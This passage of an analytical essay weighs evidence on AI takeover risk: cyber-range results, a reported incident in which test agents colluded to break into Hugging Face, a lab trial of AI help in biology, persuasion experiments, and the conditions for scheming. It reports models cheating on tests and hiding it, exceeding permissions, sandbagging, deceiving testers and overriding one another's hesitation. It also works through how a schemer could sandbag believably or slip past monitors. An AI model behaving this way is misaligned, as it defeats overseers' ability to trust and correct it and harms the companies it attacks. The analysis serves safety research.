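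The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The "just over five hours" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) may refer to that model's fastest run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't observed on its earlier ranges.

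Several flaws in the test helped the models. A set-up error let them reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login details. The range ran automatic protection software, but no security team responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. But a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He adds that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

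A test by the consultancy Booz Allen covered more of a cyberattack, from first access to full control of a defended network. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software and judged them by the network's records rather than their own claims. Only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

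In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without anyone having told them to. OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with some of its usual safeguards off. OpenAI intended each agent (a running copy of a model with its own task) to work alone and offline. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them found that they could leave one another messages in a shared system for installing software, and later used the same system to reach the internet.

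Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

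The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers before OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training runs.

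Unlike the models on AISI's ranges, these agents had to find their own way in, and the company they attacked was defending itself. They succeeded by combining previously unknown security flaws with passwords that users had accidentally made public. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, with help from AI software that sorts its security alerts. It then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The safety filters on commercial models blocked this work at first because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers, so the company ran a freely available model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

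Hugging Face is more exposed than many companies because it processes files uploaded by strangers. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. The incident is therefore good evidence of what agents can do under weak supervision, but not of how often they would succeed under strong supervision.

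The attack also bears on Karnofsky's argument, which assumes that large numbers of AIs would cooperate. Hundreds did so here, and Wijk and colleagues found that they achieved things no single agent could have, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But one group of agents slowed down another's work and ignored its requests to pause. Some agents refused to join because they considered the attack unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The attack also involved only seven hundred agents cooperating for a few days, far fewer and for far less time than the hundreds of millions that would have to cooperate in secret for months.

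The agents did little harm, but they weren't trying to destroy anything. A hostile system with the same access could presumably have deleted data or corrupted files that many developers rely on. Together with the range results, the incident is strong evidence that hacking skill can be enough to cause serious damage.

It is much weaker evidence for catastrophe. To kill ten million people, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off power, water or medical supplies to huge populations until reserves ran out and emergency measures failed. Neither the ranges nor the incident tested whether an AI could stop people from repairing what it had broken. To take over, an AI would also have to keep control of the computers it seized, but Hugging Face and OpenAI both regained control of theirs.

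### Biological weapons

A disease can spread without further effort from the attacker, so a single biological attack could lead to catastrophe more directly than a cyberattack could. But someone first has to make the pathogen in a laboratory, and much of that work is physical.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials they needed. The five tasks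 modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's chance of success runs from about a quarter of the internet group's chance to 2.6 times that chance.

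The intermediate results are more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore a better guess than no benefit.

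The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got exact genetic sequences and the matching materials wrong. The AI group therefore first requested materials sooner than the group without AI, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

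Some of these problems may already have disappeared. A wrong sequence is an error of knowledge, and newer models may make far fewer such errors than the ones in this trial, which are more than a year old. On AISI's hardest range, models went from failing every time to succeeding every time in one generation.

A lack of manual skill is harder to overcome. A beginner has to measure tiny amounts of liquid, avoid contamination and recognise when something looks wrong. A model can comment on a description or photograph, and 60% of the AI group uploaded images for analysis, but the person still has to do the work by hand. Mistakes may also take days to appear, and by then there are many possible causes. A hacking agent, by contrast, can often test a guess in seconds and try again.

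In an invented example, success requires both a correct plan and enough manual skill. Half of all beginners find a correct plan by themselves, 10% have the skill, and the two are independent, so 5% succeed. An AI that gave everyone a perfect plan would raise the success rate to 10%, but no further unless it also improved their manual skill.

The same AI could help an expert more if the expert already had the manual skill and lacked only a piece of knowledge, but a trial with beginners can't measure that. It also can't show whether a model could help design a disease worse than any that exists, because the participants were trying to reproduce established procedures.

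The researchers also gave participants a laboratory, materials and time, which someone working in secret would have to obtain. Even a finished virus is not yet a working weapon. However, five people succeeded without AI, so beginners can sometimes do this work with ordinary online help. Even a modest increase in the success rate could matter if many people tried.

Biology is therefore the field where a single success could most easily cause a catastrophe, but the trial provides little evidence that an AI's knowledge is enough to achieve that success. The argument that strength in biology alone would let an AI take over is weaker still, because a pandemic would kill people without giving the AI control over the survivors. An AI that needed people to keep its power stations running would also endanger itself by causing a pandemic.

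### Persuasion

An AI that can't do physical work might persuade someone to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The effects below are in points on that scale, compared with a neutral chat on another subject.

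| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, no human in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

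The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 factual claims, down from 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at detecting false ones.

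In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage was closer to superiority of speed than of quality. At a human pace, it was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. Its lead might therefore be smaller in a phone call or a committee meeting, where it couldn't make 37 claims before anyone could reply.

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

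Most of these effects didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, between four and ten months after most of the conversations. Among people who had discussed policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

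Suppose a campaign persuaded a tenth of all voters to have one such conversation and affected no one else. If the effect on those voters fell to 1.9 points months later, the average attitude across all voters would have moved by only about 0.2 points. That could conceivably matter in a very close vote, but people can change their attitude without changing their vote, and the other side could use AI too.

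Directing an institution is harder than winning a debate. A government department or a large company rarely makes an important decision because of one 14-minute conversation. Colleagues object, lawyers examine the plan, and rivals try to reverse it. An AI would have to know who had the authority to decide, keep their trust for months and respond when circumstances changed. It might also have to persuade people to risk their jobs or break the law, which is a much bigger request than asking for part of a £1 bonus. The experiments support concern about fraud and misleading campaigns, but they don't show that persuasion alone could produce a catastrophe or a takeover.

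Average effects could still understate one danger, because an AI looking for accomplices needs to persuade only a few unusually receptive people. If one person in a million would do something reckless after the right conversation, an AI that talked to ten million people would find about ten. An experiment with fewer than 7,000 participants would almost certainly miss such people. But the search would be conspicuous, since some of the other people the AI approached would report what it had asked them to do.

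Other AIs may be easier to recruit. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run code on the company's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. OpenAI concluded that its agents adopted one another's goals too readily, and is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

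## What deception requires of an AI

Bostrom's AI pretends to be friendly until it can win, and Karnofsky's copies appear to work for their owners while they look for computers that nobody can switch off. Both plans depend on deception, because they fail if an overseer, meaning whoever or whatever checks the AI's work and conduct, finds out too early. Deceptive acts vary widely in difficulty. A model might give one false answer, deliberately do badly on a test, or scheme, which means pretending to share its overseers' aims, perhaps for months, so that it can pursue other aims later.

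| What the AI needs | One false answer | Deliberate failure on a test | Months of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Any reason to prefer the falsehood | A reason to look weaker than it is | A goal that outlasts the current task, and a belief that hiding serves it |
| Situational awareness | Little or none | Enough to recognise the test and what a low score leads to | Enough to know its position throughout training and use |
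| Prediction of the checks | Whether anyone will check this answer | Which mistakes will look natural | What every check covers, including new ones |
| Consistency | None beyond the answer | Across questions and repeated runs | Across months, settings and copies |
| Reasoning the overseer doesn't see | Little or none | For the length of the test | Always |

Deception requires a motive for giving a false answer, although a trivial one is enough. If training rewards finished work, for example, a model may learn to report that it has finished when it hasn't. A hallucinated answer is false but not deceptive, because the model has no reason to prefer it to the truth.

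Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, also requires situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether people are training, testing or using it. The model has to recognise the test and understand that a low score might lead its developers to guard it less closely. It also has to fail believably. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions but tries to look as if it can answer only 50. If it chooses at random which answers to spoil, and chooses again when the testers repeat the test, only about 56 questions will get the same result both times. A model that could really answer only 50 would get the same result on nearly all of them. Real models vary from run to run, so the difference would be less clear, but copies that couldn't communicate would still have to choose the same questions to get wrong.

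### The overseer as the rival

None of this requires an AI to outdo humanity in every field. Its rival is the overseer, and only on the matter that the overseer is checking. Write $d_k$ for how convincing a falsehood the AI can produce in domain $k$, and $o_k$ for how convincing it has to be to get past the overseer there. The AI can deceive the overseer on that matter if

$$d_k > o_k.$$

This condition has the same form as the one in the intrusion argument. A model far ahead of its overseers in protein chemistry might convince them that a promising drug was worthless, even if it couldn't run an online T-shirt shop.

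But $o_k$ depends on more than the overseer's expertise. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and the overseer can also check things outside the model's specialty. If the model claims to have run an analysis that it never ran, an overseer who knows no chemistry will be able to see this in its activity log. To hide the lie, the model would also have to be good at falsifying the log.

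Mathematics is the field where checking can help an overseer most. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. That August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results including solutions to two problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model produced the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. An overseer who could neither find nor follow such a proof can therefore still learn whether it is valid.

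In this example, people regained oversight of work that few of them could judge by reading. It isn't a case of deception, since nothing suggests that the model tried to mislead anyone. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A readable version helps with this, and Ken Ono, the founding mathematician of the start-up Axiom, told Axios (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026) that his company also pairs readable proofs with machine-checkable ones. Lean also can't settle questions about how the work was done. For example, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

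Few fields have anything like Lean. Software tests can show that a program does what the customer wanted, but not that it does nothing else. Still, Toner's account of jaggedness is mildly reassuring, because if models improve fastest where results are easy to check, their strongest fields will tend to be those where people can most easily catch a false result. The danger may be greater in fields where a model is only fairly good but its overseers have almost no way to check its work.

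### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Bostrom's best-known argument about deception appears in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book. Bostrom imagines that driverless cars crash less often as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a promising general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. It behaves well, so they let it out. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and starts to reshape the world to suit its own values.

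The argument mixes premises about what the AI wants with premises about what it can do:

| Premise | Concerns |
|---|---|
| The AI's final goal conflicts with what people want | Motive |
| While it is weak, cooperating serves that goal better than resisting | Motive, given its situation |
| It understands this and can keep up the act during tests | Ability |
| It can tell when it has become strong enough | Ability |
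| It is then strong enough to win | Ability |

If all the ability premises hold, passing a safety test proves very little, because a skilled pretender passes too. Tests are much more informative if the AI is bad at pretending. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and it then passes ten tests. If a schemer would have an independent 20% chance of giving itself away in each test, the probability that the model is a schemer falls to about 1.2%. If a schemer would never give itself away, the probability stays at 10%.

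Bostrom's AI must also deceive well while it is still too weak to win. If skill at deception develops late or gradually, people will first meet AIs that have the motive but hide it badly. *Treacherous Turn*, on the Alignment Forum, divides "strong enough" into separate thresholds, such as being able to take what it wants by force or to resist shutdown. An uneven AI could cross those thresholds years apart. It might be able to resist shutdown long before it could defeat people, who would get a warning only if it used that ability early.

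Bostrom also describes versions of the treacherous turn that require very different abilities. In one, an AI deliberately malfunctions so that the engineers who examine it draw a false lesson and trust their next system too much. That AI must predict how experts will interpret its failure and what goals they will give its successor, which would be hard even for a brilliant strategist.

In another version, the AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It is sincerely helpful until it becomes intelligent enough to realise that it could do this by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Until then it has nothing to hide, so its good behaviour in tests isn't deceptive. Finding that current models are poor deceivers therefore gives little reassurance about this version. The AI needs to deceive people only between having the idea and becoming too strong to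 stop, and if it is already that strong when it has the idea, it never needs to deceive them.

### Carlsmith's conditions for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether ordinary training methods would produce an AI that deceives its developers on purpose. By a schemer he means a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He examines three conditions:

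- **Situational awareness.** The model understands that it is in training and what the training rewards. This is an ability.
- **A goal that reaches beyond the episode.** The episode is the period over which training directly pushes the model to care about results. Caring about what happens afterwards is a motive.
- **A decision to perform well as a way of gaining power.** This is partly a motive and partly an ability, because the model has to want power, at least as a means, and work out that good performance leads to it.

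An AI may need only modest abilities to deceive. Carlsmith notes that a model might not need to know which company is training it, since it could reason that its best strategy is probably to perform well now and learn more later, whichever company it is. He expects an AI assistant that answers email and schedules meetings to develop fuller awareness of its situation by default, because that work requires knowledge of the time, the user and its own abilities. Such awareness is less clearly necessary for programming or some AI safety research, and he suggests that developers try to avoid it there. This would deliberately produce an AI with uneven abilities, expert in its specialty but ignorant of its own situation.

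Carlsmith is less sure about the motive. His argument for it is that almost any ambitious long-term goal, whether producing paperclips or spreading happiness, could give a model a reason to perform well now, while a model that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. Training could therefore produce a schemer in many more ways, although it may favour non-schemers for other reasons.

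One objection is that training would keep changing the schemer's goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly adjusts their brain to make them better at stacking. They might well end up caring mostly about bricks. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could make a model perform worse than one that just did the task.

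The reward for scheming may also be distant. Carlsmith, writing before any GPT-6 existed, imagines one that is too weak to take over, though GPT-8 will be strong enough. GPT-6 might have to influence the values of GPT-7, which would then influence those of GPT-8, all under human monitoring. Or it could help GPT-8 and trust it to share power afterwards.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model trained by standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks. He assumes that the model is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and is aware of its situation, and he says the number comes from his gut. Because these assumptions include most of the abilities that scheming requires, the number is mainly an estimate of whether the model would have a motive to scheme. It doesn't apply directly to a model with large gaps in its abilities.

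### The cost of a single slip

Long deceptions are fragile because small chances of error add up. Suppose a schemer makes a revealing mistake in any one interaction with probability $s$, and its overseers detect and correctly interpret such a mistake with probability $c$. If the interactions are independent, its chance of staying hidden through $n$ of them is

$$P(\text{hidden}) = (1-sc)^n.$$

If a scheming AI slips once per thousand interactions and its overseers catch every slip, its chance of getting through 10,000 interactions undetected is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance, it could slip only about once in a million interactions. Scheming therefore seems to require an AI to be good at concealment even where it is weakest, because a model that keeps its secret perfectly in English can still reveal it in Welsh, and skill in another domain, such as chemistry, doesn't make up for that.

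But the overseers also need to be reliable. If they catch only one slip in a hundred, the schemer's chance of staying hidden rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 90%. Current models make so many ordinary errors that people could easily mistake a revealing one for another hallucination.

A patient schemer would also have fewer chances to slip than the formula suggests, because most of the time it would do its job well and there would be little to catch apart from its private reasoning. Carlsmith expects scheming to affect performance more noticeably if the AI actively undermines safety or security work while people still control it. He also suggests making real opportunities to escape hard to tell from traps. The schemer would then have to risk exposure or pass up real chances. So the objection about slips is strong against an AI that carries out sabotage for months but much weaker against one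 that only waits.

### Evidence from current models

Current models do mislead people in the short run. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the probability of cheating on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. One of the test's creators says that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. That is more consistent with a habit of taking shortcuts than with commitment to a hidden aim.

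OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, partly because in tests it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a difficult balance between persistence and staying within limits.

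These accounts rely on a Wall Street Journal report and leave out how often the model misled its testers. A model whose only goal was to finish its current task could have done everything they describe. They are therefore evidence that the model gave false answers, but not that it had a goal that lasts beyond the task.

In a simulated test, AISI found deception that took more effort. GPT-6 Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and AISI warned that the model may have behaved differently because it realised the setting was a simulation.

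The evidence on deliberate underperformance is more limited. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the model sometimes underperformed strategically in adversarial tests. Because those tests were about evading monitoring, they are better evidence that the model can underperform on purpose than that it would choose to.

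Models' situational awareness has grown. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. They add that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some behavioural tests. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

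But recognising a test is different from knowing what the test is for, as a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen shows. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how the same models behaved in roughly comparable real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the results:

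| Measure | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Model's written reasoning mentions being in a test | 57.0% to 83.7% of cases | 4.6% to 23.5% of cases |
| Success at respecting warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 points lower than in real use | Higher for all six models |

The models did worse in the test, whereas one would expect an AI that behaves well only under observation to do better. A likely reason is that many of them misidentified the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases and the real ones match only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

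These figures suggest that a schemer with the same abilities would often misjudge when to behave well. If it behaved well only when its written reasoning identified a test, it would misbehave in 16% to 43% of test cases. It would also mistake some real work for a test and miss chances to scheme. However, a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so the true share of missed tests could be lower. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

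One response is to make tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models in simulated use showed about as much awareness of being tested as models in real use, which was not true of models in traditional tests. A model can still recognize a simulation if a simulated tool returns inconsistent results.

None of these results shows a model scheming for months, but a successful schemer would be hard to find by testing behaviour alone. Outside researchers are now looking at other kinds of evidence. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can make them try, whether they have tried during internal use, and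 whether monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

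## Long plans and unreliable execution

Months of deception, like most takeover plans, would require an AI to take many actions without making a ruinous mistake. The best-known evidence on how well models do this is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can run unattended.

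### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

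$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model given tasks at its 50% horizon fails as often as it succeeds, and even at its 80% horizon it fails one time in five. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, as able to do some tasks that take experts hours but reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

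### The latest figures

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the 80% horizon on METR's chart as about 4 hours.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, mainly because it had few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

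Cheating makes the figures even less certain. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR treats such cases, the model's 50% horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

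METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures presumably refer to tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate.

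The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Nearly all of METR's original tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in these fields had also grown exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A horizon two orders of magnitude shorter than 16 hours is less than ten minutes. A plan that mixes hacking with negotiation and physical work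 would therefore include steps with very different horizons, the shortest of which might be minutes.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every stretch of a task, however much it has already done. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

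$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With a half-life $h$ of 16 hours, the agent has about a 4% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. A 160-hour task, which would take a person four working weeks, lasts ten half-lives, so the agent completes it on average once in 1,024 attempts.

The model predicts a longer 80% horizon for Mythos Preview than the roughly 3.1 hours METR measured. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the discrepancy is larger. The model does even worse for Claude Opus 4.5, predicting an 80% horizon of 93 minutes when METR measured 27.

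METR's curve has an extra number, $\beta$, and can match both of Mythos Preview's horizons if $\beta$ is about 0.84. The two formulas then give:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Curve through both horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 3.1 hours | 87% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 32% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 12.5% |

At four weeks the two predictions differ by a factor of more than 100. Both are extrapolations, because METR had almost no tasks near that length to test in May. Success may plausibly fall more slowly than Ord's model predicts, because some short tasks contain a step the AI can't do and some long ones consist of work it does reliably. Averaging over these tasks gives more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones than a single failure rate would.

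The prediction for long tasks also changes quickly as models improve. If GPT-6 Astra's half-life is 40 hours, Ord's formula gives it a 1-in-16 chance of completing the 160-hour task, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a half-life of 16 hours. Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% on a task of fixed length takes about six doublings of the half-life, or 22 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. On these assumptions, models would become reliable at dangerous long plans about two years after they first have an even chance of completing them. The delay could be much longer for work that depends on judgement.

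### Trying again

An AI that almost always fails at a task could still succeed by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-1,024 chance of success, about 710 attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success. At 160 hours per attempt, one person would need 113,600 hours, or about 57 years at 2,000 hours a year, but hundreds of copies of a model could make all the attempts at once.

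This works only if failures are cheap and nobody notices them. Suppose an AI makes one attempt after another. Each succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $q$ of alerting someone who stops the whole campaign. Its chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

If people notice one failure in a hundred, the AI's chance of eventually succeeding is about 9%, even with unlimited attempts. If they notice one in ten, it is about 1%. But with the 12.5% success rate from the other curve, the AI would still have a 59% chance when people notice one failure in ten. Anyone who relies on defenders to stop repeated attempts therefore needs to know how likely each attempt is to succeed.

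The attempts may not be independent either. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If every attempt had independent, even odds, ten attempts at a task would almost certainly include a success. But if GPT-5 has even odds only on the third it sometimes solves, ten attempts at each task would solve about 67% of the tasks.

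However, six failed attempts are weak evidence that GPT-5 can "never" solve a task. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all six about half the time, so GPT-5 might solve some of these tasks if given a hundred attempts. Six failures also can't rule out a success rate of one in a thousand.

Bigger budgets have also brought smaller gains than one might expect. In an early test on machine-learning research, METR found that AI agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, but that people gained more from extra time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a later test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each run could cost up to $10,000. By METR's rough estimate, human labour had cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Beyond a budget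 of about $3,300, no model remained better value than people. The task was close to ideal for repeated attempts, since the agents could measure the speed themselves and failure carried no penalty. Newer models might do considerably better.

### Failures that point nowhere

How much repetition helps depends on whether a model goes wrong in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divide a model's errors over repeated runs into bias, the part that is consistent, and variance, the part that changes from one run to the next. In the usual squared-error version,

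$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

A model whose estimates of a bridge's load are always 20 tons too high has an incoherence of 0, while one whose estimates scatter around the right answer has an incoherence of 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures were. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings but not all. They conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

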